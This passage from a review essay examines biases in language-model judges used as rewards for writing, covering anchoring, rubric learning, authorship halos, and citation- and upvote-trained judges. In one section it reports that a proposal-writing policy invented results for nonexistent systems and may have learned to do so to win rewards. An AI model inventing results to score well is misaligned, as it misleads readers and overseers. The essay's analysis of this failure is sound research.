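| A bad answer with its score | 73.8% |
| An example from a different category | 72.4% |

The gains are small, and the differences between types of example could be due to chance. An example from another category helped as much as a good answer from the same category, so Lail and Markham suggest that examples steady the judge's scale rather than teach it about a particular kind of quality. When they averaged eight marks for each answer, accuracy was 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad answer as the example, while a one-sentence criterion still added about two points.

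Examples can have a much larger effect if most of them carry the same verdict. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos by comparing each one with a correct answer. They varied the four examples with verdicts in the judge's prompt while keeping the 200 answers the same. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers.

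| Verdicts in the examples | Answers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| Two of each, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

The judge became far more lenient when most of the examples it saw were accepted, but it didn't become stricter when most were rejected. A second dataset showed the same pattern, and there the judge shown mostly accepted examples accepted 19.5 points more than people did. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards accepting, so examples that push the same way have more effect. They tested only one set of examples with each kind of imbalance, and the mostly accepted set also contained a different mix of question types.

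If these verdicts were used as rewards, the leniency would not cancel out. Assuming independent drafts, raising the acceptance rate from 58% to 86% would increase the share of groups of eight drafts that provide no training signal from about 1% to 30%.

The two balanced sets of examples led to almost the same acceptance rate, but the judge made 82 errors with one and 69 with the other, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 13 answers. A developer's choice of examples can therefore change which answers pass, even when the overall pass rate barely changes. A judge of stories might be even more sensitive to the examples, since it has no correct answer to compare each story with, but this study doesn't establish that.

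### Scores from an earlier round

A judge may also see a text's earlier score, for example when a system has a model revise a draft until it passes. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts, five of them creative writing, from 0 to 5. In one condition, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave them the attempt number and an earlier score. They had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about quality.

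Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when the prompt included these details. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks fell the most, by an average of 0.71 points, while those from Llama-3.1-8B, the exception, barely changed. Across the models, marks fell by 0.28 points for creative writing and 0.05 for code reviews. The prompt also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole drop.

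If every draft in a group carried the same details and lost the same amount, GRPO would cancel the drop. The risk is greater if drafts carry different earlier scores, and the evidence on this is mixed. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average mark fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new mark by about 0.27, so two equally good summaries with earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 could end up nearly 0.8 points apart. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only one text per task, so they couldn't observe whether the ranking of drafts for the same request changed.

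On the same summary, they also told GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score. The warning did not reduce the average drop, which was 0.46 points with it and 0.43 without it, but it almost eliminated the effect of the earlier score's size, which is the part that could reorder drafts. The warning might therefore still be useful in training, although this evidence comes from one model and one text. Asking the judge to reason through each criterion before scoring made both effects larger.

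An earlier verdict can also change decisions about individual items. In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 sorted business messages that people had already labelled into three classes. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, the model switched to that label on 17 of the 167 messages it otherwise classified correctly. When the warning was added, it did so on 7 of 163. Kapetanovic and colleagues found no instruction that worked reliably across their tests and recommend leaving irrelevant earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

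## Training towards admired works

The anchors described so far were mostly answers by other models. A developer could also use canonical examples, works chosen because people already admire them, such as prizewinners or works that passed editorial review. Such works would be too strong to compare directly with most policies' outputs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead use admired works to rewrite the judge's rubric, then train the policy on that rubric. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had fine-tuned a model on authors' books to imitate their writing, but here the admired works influence only the grader.

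The work comes from FAIR, a research laboratory at Meta. Its aim is to reduce "AI slop", meaning fluent text of low quality.

### Judges that preferred the replacement

The Meta team removed one section (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) from published computer science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each wrote a replacement of about the same length. Both models then judged whether the replacement or the original was better, reading each pair in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The team then had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section. When the judges used those rubrics, they preferred the replacement every time.

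Li and colleagues call this a failure because they expect a good judge to rank expert writing above a model's. That is an assumption, since they report no test in which people compared the replacements with the originals. It is reasonable for well-written papers, but the whole method depends on it, because from this point a rubric counts as better if it favours the human text.

### How the rubrics and the policy improve in turn

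The method repeats five steps.

1. The team collects admired passages with their surrounding text, and a model writes its own version of each passage from the same context.
2. A model reads the context and writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria. It follows a set of instructions that the team calls a meta-prompt.
3. A judge marks both versions from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The score is the weighted average, multiplied by a length factor that gives full credit between 88% and 115% of the original's length and falls to zero over a further 20%.
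4. Another model, the optimiser, rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the human–model gap. After several revisions, the team keeps the best version.
5. GRPO trains the policy on rubrics written with that meta-prompt. The cycle then starts again with the trained policy, until the optimiser can no longer find a gap.

The team first tried steps 1 to 4 on 52 sections from 13 papers, using eight papers to revise the meta-prompt and five to check it. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, wrote the replacement sections and rubrics and gave the marks, and Kimi K2.6 was the optimiser. On the five papers used for checking, the gap started at −4.2, meaning the judge strongly favoured the model's sections. The gap became positive at the fourth revision and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth.

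The average mark for the admired human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, which is still only half marks, while the average for the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. About three-quarters of the change in the gap therefore came from lower marks for the model's sections. The revised rubrics mainly describe what is wrong with a model's sections. (The final marks imply a gap of 2.3, so they may come from a different revision than the peak gap.)

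The team took some precautions against trivial ways of widening the gap, telling the optimiser to widen it "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". It gave the optimiser the average marks, the names and weights of the criteria, and a one-line reason for each verdict, but withheld the passages and anything from the five checking papers. It also limited the length of the meta-prompt so that the optimiser couldn't just keep adding criteria.

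### What the revised rubrics reward

The original meta-prompt called for rubrics based on the paper's specific content, including the claims, methods and results that a good section should convey. The resulting rubrics worked as checklists, so a model could score well by packing a summary of the whole paper into its introduction, while a human author who left details for later sections lost marks.

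The best revised meta-prompt reverses this. It gives 35% to 40% of the weight to staying within the section's scope, 25% to 30% to selecting the right material, 15% to 20% to concision and 10% to 15% to precise detail that belongs in the section. A single minor detail from elsewhere in the paper caps the scope score at 5. The instructions describe omission as a virtue and rank a slightly generic passage that stays within scope above a detailed one that doesn't.

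These rules address a real fault, and many readers would welcome an introduction that leaves more detail to the rest of the paper. But some of the rules are narrow conventions. They forbid describing methods in the abstract or giving results there in more detail than broad gains, outlining how the method works in the introduction, and mentioning the paper's own system anywhere in the related-work section. Plenty of good papers do these things. Nothing in the optimisation prevented rules that count against such papers, unless the papers were among the eight it learned from.

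### Scores after training

For the main experiments, the team trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. A much larger Qwen model judged its outputs during training, but GPT-5.6 scored the final results, so learning the training judge's quirks could do little to raise the final scores. Scores are relative to the human originals, which count as 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
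| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuations of stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

For papers, the team learned three sets of rubrics and trained the policy on the first two. Each overall score is the lowest of the scores on the three sets. The separate scores show more about what the policy learned than the overall score does.

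| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human originals | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, the policy scored higher than the human originals on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the second set of rubrics fell sharply and its score on the third didn't change. The second round reversed the fall and raised the third score to 9.6. That rise is the best evidence of a general improvement, because the policy never trained on the third set and the team had designed it to expose the policy's remaining faults.

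The second rubrics also show how much a rubric depends on the model it was learned against. The team designed them to separate human writing from the work of the once-trained policy. On the test papers, eight of the ten models, including the untrained Qwen, scored higher on these rubrics than the human originals. The rubrics the optimiser found largely described the once-trained policy's faults and didn't separate human writing from model writing in general.

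The policy for stories had only one round of training, and the team tested it on the rubrics it had trained on. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 is hard to interpret because the other models had not trained on those rubrics. The paper results suggest that it might have scored much lower on new rubrics.

Li and colleagues attribute the small gain on Wikipedia partly to the training judge, which was too weak to detect the full difference between human and model writing. With one set of Wikipedia rubrics, the gap between human writing and Muse Spark's was 1.10 when measured by the training judge and 2.64 when measured by GPT-5.6. But the training judge also measured only about half of GPT-5.6's gap on stories, and training on stories worked well. Another possible reason is that the policy had to write each Wikipedia section from little more than a title and a heading. The subjects were often obscure,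 and a better rubric can't supply facts that a small model lacks.

People judged only a few of the results. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained policy's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 on their own papers, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. Margins this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. They also compared the trained policy only with its untrained version, so the results can't show whether it writes as well as the human authors or the best other models.

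Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced in September that the team had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that the human evidence consisted of these 38 judgements and that nobody outside Meta had yet tested the method. The October paper, however, describes the human studies as small and preliminary, and acknowledges that the rubrics may favour the team's own model and don't fully capture expert quality.

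### Who chose the admired works

Developers also decide whose writing counts as good when they select text for a model's first stage of training. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examines this choice. In the Meta experiments, the standard for good writing came from a small number of texts. The story optimiser learned from 32 passages of about 300 words each, fewer than 10,000 words in all, and the first paper optimiser learned from 32 sections of eight papers. The policy trained on far more material, including 2,290 passages from 229 other books, but in the main story runs the original authors' continuations of those passages affected only how much it had to write.

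For stories, the team chose public-domain novels by winners of the Nobel Prize in Literature and early winners of the Pulitzer Prize. American copyright law limits this pool almost entirely to books published before 1931, so the standard contains almost nothing from the past century of fiction. The team also preferred each author's less-downloaded titles, because a model is less likely to have memorised them. The chosen book may therefore be one that neither a prize jury nor many readers singled out, even though its author won a prize.

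For Wikipedia, the team used articles with Featured or Good status, which the site's editors award after a review. Their approval applies to the text itself, but it also reflects an encyclopedia's house style, which requires neutrality and thorough sourcing and leaves little room for a distinctive voice.

The papers had a weaker human endorsement. Their authors had published them, but Muse Spark 1.1 chose which ones to use for learning rubrics. It rated 400 papers on qualities such as clarity, structure and concision, then gave each an overall mark, and the 13 highest-rated were used. Li and colleagues recommend taking the standard from outside the systems under test, but for papers they did so only in part, because they also tested Muse Spark as a writer. It had initially marked its own sections well above those from the papers it had rated most highly.

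The team tested whether the learned rubrics track quality by comparing GPT-5.6's sections with those of human papers at three levels of writing quality.

| Quality of the human papers | Human–model gap |
| --- | --- |
| Low | +0.37 |
| Medium | +0.95 |
| High | +1.39 |

The gap grows with quality, as expected if the rubrics reward good writing. This pattern also supports the choice of admired examples, since weak ones would have given the optimiser little to learn from. But the paper describes only one measure of writing quality, Muse Spark's rating. If Muse Spark also sorted these papers, the result shows that two model-based standards agree, and human readers might have ranked the papers differently.

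Even the weak papers scored higher than GPT-5.6. Their authors may have written better sections because they knew what mattered in their own work, or about a quarter of the gap between the high-quality papers and GPT-5.6 may come from rewarding traits that human papers share whatever their quality. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Indistinguishable from the admired set

The training data labels each text by whether an admired human wrote it. A rubric can widen the gap between the admired texts and the model's output by using any feature that distinguishes them, whether or not it makes the writing better. Meta's researchers compare their method to generative adversarial networks, in which one model learns to produce convincing examples while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

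Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a language model with a discriminator directly. If a feature appears in a share h of the human texts and a share m of the policy's, an ideal discriminator that sees only this feature estimates the probability that a text is human as

D = h / (h + m)

when it sees equal numbers of each. Suppose 30% of admired stories end without resolving the plot, but only 10% of the policy's do. An unresolved ending then earns 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and a resolved one earns 0.70 / 1.60 = 0.44. Training favours unresolved endings until 30% of the policy's stories have them. At that point both kinds earn 0.5, and the ending no longer affects the reward.

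By contrast, if a fixed rubric includes a criterion that favours unresolved endings, every such ending earns the credit, and training can continue until no story resolves its plot. Only the next round of rubric learning could correct this. Meta's policy seems to have overshot in this way on stories, judging by its prose style.

| Feature of the story continuations | Human | Untrained | Trained on rubrics | Trained on rubrics and style |
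| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The untrained model's sentences were too short, and training on rubrics made them 59% longer than the human authors'. For the last column, the team multiplied the rubric reward by a score computed from twelve such features. Each feature earned full credit within one standard deviation of the human value and progressively less beyond that. This brought most of the distorted features back towards human levels without changing the rubric score. The judge therefore scored two quite different prose styles the same, even though one could still be distinguished from human writing by a simple count.

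Resembling human writing is also different from writing well. Damani and colleagues trained a model on highly rated stories from Reddit. A policy rewarded only by the discriminator kept a human-like mix of features such as genre and tone, but a judge model rated its stories poorly. A policy rewarded only for the judge's preference won more comparisons but became less varied and less human-like. Combining the two rewards raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, still well below the 50% that would mean equality. The team gave the discriminator short descriptions of the stories because it can rely on differences such as wordiness or formatting when given the raw text.

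The signal also becomes less reliable as the policy improves. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) rewards a critic for identifying the expert's answer in a pair, and rewards the policy when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. The critic is asked which answer is better but rewarded for picking the expert's, so training treats the expert's answer as the better one. If the policy were perfect, the critic could only guess, and its random verdicts would be useless as a reward. Cai and colleagues therefore let the critic declare a tie, which they found crucial for performance. On poetry, their policy's win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the baselines', as judged by GPT-5.

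If the optimiser finds no difference, the policy may have matched the admired writers, or the judge or optimiser may be too weak to detect the differences that remain. Li and colleagues found signs of such weakness. Qwen3.5-27B still preferred Muse Spark's stories and Wikipedia sections to the human ones when it applied the learned rubrics, and Muse Spark struggled to find a positive gap as the optimiser. They also trained the rubric writer and the policy together until the rubric writer could no longer separate the policy's stories from the human ones, but those stories scored only 6.0 out of 10 on the rubrics from the main experiment.

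None of the main experiments reached the point where the method is meant to stop. The third set of rubrics for papers still showed a small gap, and the gaps for stories and Wikipedia articles were much larger.

Good work that differs from the admired texts can score poorly under either kind of reward. If a feature appears in none of those texts, h and an ideal discriminator's reward are both zero, however well the feature works. With a rubric, an unusual text can still earn credit for concision or coherence, but the rubric can also prohibit a feature because the admired texts lack it. For example, the abstract of *Escaping the Verifier* explains the method and gives its gains on three tasks to one decimal place. Many researchers would find those details useful, but the abstract would lose marks for them under Meta's revised meta-prompt.

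A broader set of admired works would reduce this risk but not remove it. If the set contained equal numbers of spare and ornate stories, training against an ideal discriminator would lead the policy to write both kinds. But a rubric learned from average gaps would tend towards criteria that most of the set meets, and might not reward the distinctive strengths of either style.

### When the judge knows who wrote the text

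Admired works also carry a reputation, and a judge told a text's origin may score it differently. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which passage better matched the named style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones and some saw them swapped.

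| Labels shown | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Models choosing GPT-4's passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The correct labels named Queneau, whose reputation might have influenced the result, so the researchers also tested the models with plain labels and with one that credited "an award-winning AI", and found the same pattern. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

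This effect runs in the opposite direction to self-preference. Meta's judges favoured model-written sections when they weren't told who wrote them, while the judges in the Queneau experiments favoured whatever was labelled as human-written.

Swapping the labels could even lead the models to favour a version that broke an easily checked rule. One exercise bans the letter "e". Wright's translation obeys the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of runs with correct labels and 63.9% with swapped ones. People, by contrast, chose it less often when they thought a human had written it. For a passage in Cockney dialect, swapping the labels raised the models' preference for GPT-4's version from 23.1% to 89.7%.

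Across 5,846 pairs of judgements in the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed the model's choice 32.5% of the time. When a model discussed in both judgements whether the passages followed the rules of the style, its argument switched sides in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may not show what caused the choice. Still, the difference suggests that a rubric based on clarity might be less vulnerable to reputation than one based on fit with a genre.

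A developer who names an anchor's author therefore risks making the anchor harder to beat for reasons unrelated to the writing. If a label lowered the policy's chance of beating an anchor from 49.4% to 29.8%, the share of eight-draft groups that provide no training signal would rise from about 1% to 6%, assuming independent drafts. The label could also change what the judge counts as a strength, which is the larger danger because it could alter which drafts win.

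Removing the author's name may not be enough if the judge recognises the text. In rubric learning, a judge that recognised a Nobel laureate's prose might give it higher marks under any rubric, which would widen the gap in scores even if the rubric didn't measure quality any better. To exclude memorised text, Meta's team dropped any story or Wikipedia passage if a model could reproduce at least 20 consecutive words of it, or more than 5% of its 13-word sequences. But a model might recognise an author from the characters or the style without being able to reproduce the passage.

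Haverals and Martin varied the labels but didn't test recognition, so it isn't clear whether recognising an author has the same effect as reading their name. A developer could test this by asking the judge to name the author of each admired passage, then checking whether the human–model gap is larger for the passages it identifies correctly.

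## Citations and upvotes as a community's verdict

Prize juries and editorial boards are small, but much larger groups record their approval without being asked when researchers cite papers and readers upvote stories. A developer can use such a record, or community signal, as a training label, as the greetings study did with clicks and copies. These labels are cheap and come from far more people than a developer could hire, but people cite papers and upvote stories for many reasons besides quality.

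### Training a judge to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, drew on 2.1 million preprints from an online archive. They paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, and labelled the more cited one as preferred. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the larger count, so a pair with 100 and 75 citations was excluded. This produced 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them in physics.

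Citation counts are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few papers collect very many, and *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) notes that no single distribution fits them all. Comparing papers in pairs avoids this problem because the judge only has to predict which paper has more citations. But it discards information, since a lead of 8 citations and a lead of 5,000 produce the same label.

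The judge read the title, abstract and date of each paper in a pair, wrote out its reasoning and named one paper. GRPO training gave it a reward of 1 for naming the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The team then tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps, each at least 32 citations and at least half the larger count. An answer counted only if the judge chose correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

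The table shows the results for the version with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
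| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, the best model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test, 1.1 points below the trained model. On 1,000 pairs, that difference could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. Training on citations therefore brought a fairly small open-weight model level with a leading commercial one, but not clearly ahead. The biology result is also uncertain, because the improvement was nine pairs out of 160.

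The 2025 papers matter because a judge may have learned from its training data which older papers became famous. In one of the team's examples, the judge's stated reason for choosing a 2010 particle-physics paper was that the method had become a standard tool, which reflects knowledge of the paper's reception rather than foresight. But the judge scored 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the model it was built on, so such knowledge can't explain most of its success.

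### More cited or better

The prompt asks the judge to determine "which paper has a higher citation count". It doesn't ask which paper is better. Tong and colleagues connect the two by definition. They define a paper's potential impact as

impact = expected citations in year 1 + expected citations in year 2 + …

with no final year, and they define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact. In support they cite Hume's view that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

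Some of the judge's correct answers show how much citations and quality can differ. In one pair, it described Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models as a product announcement, and a paper on extracting structured information from text as a research contribution with a clear technical innovation. It still chose the Google report, partly for its "brand power", and was right that the report had more citations. In another pair, it correctly chose a software library for processing 3D data over a paper proposing a new method. Researchers cite a library whenever they use it, whether or not it is original.

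The study removes some of these other influences and leaves others in place.

| What else can raise a paper's citations | What the study does about it |
| --- | --- |
| More time to collect them | Matches every pair by date |
| A field that cites more | Matches every pair by narrow field |
| A well-known author or department | Withholds names, and adds a test on 541 pairs that each share a computer scientist |
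| A popular topic within the field | Adds a test on 245 pairs with similar titles and abstracts |
| A famous product named in the abstract | Nothing specific |
| A tool or library that others reuse | Nothing specific |

Training still improved the judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points on the two additional tests, so they had learned to do more than recognise popular topics. But these controls applied only to testing. The training labels reflected authors' fame and topics' popularity, and the judges could learn from any hint of either in an abstract.

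The result for online attention doesn't separate popularity from quality either. The score used counts mentions in places such as news and social media, and Tong and colleagues point out that it measures attention rather than scientific quality. The conference reviews are better evidence because reviewers assess the work itself. But those pairs mostly match one of the best-rated submissions with one of the worst, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so a judge could do well on them without being able to rank two good papers.

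Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect signal, that their controls can't remove every bias and that some important papers gain recognition late. The 2025 test can't detect late recognition, because the team counted citations for those papers in July 2026, at most about 19 months after publication. They also accept that taste may include more than predicting impact, such as judging whether an experiment is feasible or recognising a distinctive idea.

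### Proposing ideas that should be cited

The team next used a judge to train a policy that proposes research. The policy read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up. It wrote eight proposals for each paper, and each proposal's reward was its win rate against the other seven. The judge was a smaller version with four billion parameters, which had scored 77.3% on the main test. It again predicted which paper would have more citations, this time assuming that both appeared at the same time.

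GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then answered the same question about citations, comparing the trained policy's ideas with those of the untrained policy. By majority vote, the larger trained policy won 81.5% of comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from later in the year. It won 61.0% against GPT-5.2's own ideas and 58.5% against GLM-5's, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro's.

Citation training explains only part of this success. When the same small judge had no citation training, the policy trained against it still won 73.0% of comparisons with the untrained policy. So nearly three-quarters of the improvement over an even 50% came from training against a general-purpose judge.

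The larger weakness, which the team acknowledges, is that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The policy wrote each abstract as though the work were finished. One proposed a system for financial reasoning and reported that it made fewer errors than existing models, although the system did not exist. The judge and the three evaluators read such invented results, so the policy may have learned partly to invent more attractive results. The evaluators had predicted real papers' citations with 84.4% accuracy, but real abstracts usually describe experiments that took place.

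Experts who review AI proposals do distinguish presentation from substance. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four research areas. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. On a measure of how well their ideas matched the research community's, the models reached 18% of the human level. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to real 2026 papers in presentation and furthest in expected success.

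Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst in that review. This is some evidence for community signals, because it suggests that the directions a community ignores are often weak. Zhong and colleagues didn't evaluate the policy trained on citations.

### Stories and upvotes

For fiction, the closest equivalent to a citation count is a story's upvotes. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the preferred one has clearly more upvotes. The training set has 43,827 pairs from stories posted before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs from later stories.

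Upvotes also depend on timing and length, so the team tried to remove both influences. They kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later, which rules out extra time on the site as the reason for its lead. That story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs, and they discarded pairs until length didn't predict which story had more upvotes. These steps mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on a far larger set without date matching levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained with date matching but without balanced lengths, reached 70% but was strongly biased towards longer stories.

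With the full procedure, the best of the trained judges agreed with the upvotes on 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge. Training a judge to write out its reasoning before giving its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%. The untrained judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may match the trained judges.

To test whether the training carried over to new stories, Fein and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The best reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 paid readers in the United States and Britain compared the two. The readers chose the model's top pick 56.4% of the time. The preprint reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this task. The reward model therefore learned some preferences that other readers share, but 56.4% is a small lead for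 a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories.

It seems to have learned partly the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. In one winner, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then reaches for the shampoo. They also trained a simple model to identify features that predicted upvotes. Detailed inner thoughts, witty dialogue and stories about storytelling predicted more upvotes, while long explanations of an invented world and vivid descriptions of pain or death predicted fewer. Fein and colleagues take these features as signs of writing quality, and some surely are, but a literary magazine might well value a vivid description of dying over a surprising joke.

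The reward model did badly on the five sets of writing comparisons that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu assembled. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 66.8% on the fifth. On the set from *Art or Artifice?*, it agreed with the experts 47.2% of the time, far less often than o3 did. This may be partly because it was trained on human stories, while these sets consist largely of AI text. Still, a developer couldn't use it in place of expert readers, or even LMArena users, whose votes it predicted 53.8% of the time.

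Fein and colleagues warn in their preprint that upvotes may also reflect social dynamics and an author's reputation. They add that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that the benchmark reflects "the consensus preferences of these groups".

### Asking specialists directly

*TASTE*, a 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton at Anthropic, uses specialists' preferences instead of community signals. It tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

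Before discussion, the specialists' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% where a researcher felt strongly confident. The team then kept only strongly confident preferences with a gap of at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these labels.

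The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. Only Claude Fable 5, at 60%, scored above the range expected from guessing, and only narrowly. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do that well about half the time. Fable 5 may have been doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort reasoning. Asking the models for their own judgement, instead of a prediction of one researcher's, raised some scores and lowered others, and none exceeded 62%.

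The human figure is uncertain too. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, and the estimate could have been from 70% to 82%, depending on which surplus pairs the team dropped. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a few researchers on the cases where they felt most confident, and other safety researchers might choose differently.

### Why a crowd can be easier to predict than a specialist

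The 82.7% for citations and the 60% for safety proposals aren't directly comparable. The citation test used pairs with large gaps in citations, and some of its abstracts contained clues, such as the name of a famous product. The safety proposals all came from one system, which had polished them to a similar length and format. They also described work not yet done, whereas the abstracts reported results.

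But crowds are also easier to predict for a statistical reason. Suppose each member of a community prefers paper A to paper B with probability 0.55, independently of the others. A judge that always picks A will match one person's choice 55% of the time, the majority of 11 people 63% of the time and the majority of 101 people 84% of the time. Individual differences cancel out in the total, so even a weak shared preference makes the majority's choice easy to predict. This may also partly explain why the upvote-trained judge matched 78% of vote totals but only 56.4% of individual readers' choices on new stories.

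Real citations aren't independent, because researchers find papers through other papers' references. A paper's early lead in citations can therefore grow for reasons unrelated to the work, which is another reason for a judge to predict visibility.

But noise in individual preferences can't fully explain the models' poor results on the safety proposals. If the estimate of 77% is roughly right, other specialists could predict the labels much better than the models, so the specialists must have shared some standard that the models didn't apply.

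Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgements of importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but barely with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgements of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but barely with the models' own. The models could apparently detect some of what the researchers valued, but it had little effect on which proposals they chose.

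Training on citations might not correct this. A paper gains citations when many people can use it or work on its topic, and the citation judge's explanations repeatedly favoured broad relevance and easy adoption. A specialist choosing the next project may care more about whether anyone has already done it. Baig and colleagues didn't test a judge trained on citations, so its performance on their proposals is unknown.

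The specialists' recorded discussions also suggest that a community's later response could not settle every disagreement. A model sorted 129 of their disagreements by cause. In 23%, the specialists made different predictions that an experiment could test, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. A citation count might show which proposal other researchers found more useful, but not how much novelty should have counted.

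## What happens to a judge's preferences when a model is trained on them

Training rewards the policy every time its output satisfies one of the judge's preferences. A preference too weak to notice in a single comparison can therefore become a pattern in almost everything the policy writes.

### How a slight preference grows

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured a weak preference of this kind in people. They first had Meta's Llama 3.2 Base and Llama 3.2 Instruct, whose post-training included human preferences, finish 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base. This is an increase of 8,342%, although the Base figure represents only one or two uses.

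Juzek and Ward then made 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for length and topic, in which one version had many of the words Instruct favoured and the other had few. AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the participants came from countries there where English is widely used, mostly in Africa. In 4,039 choices, they preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

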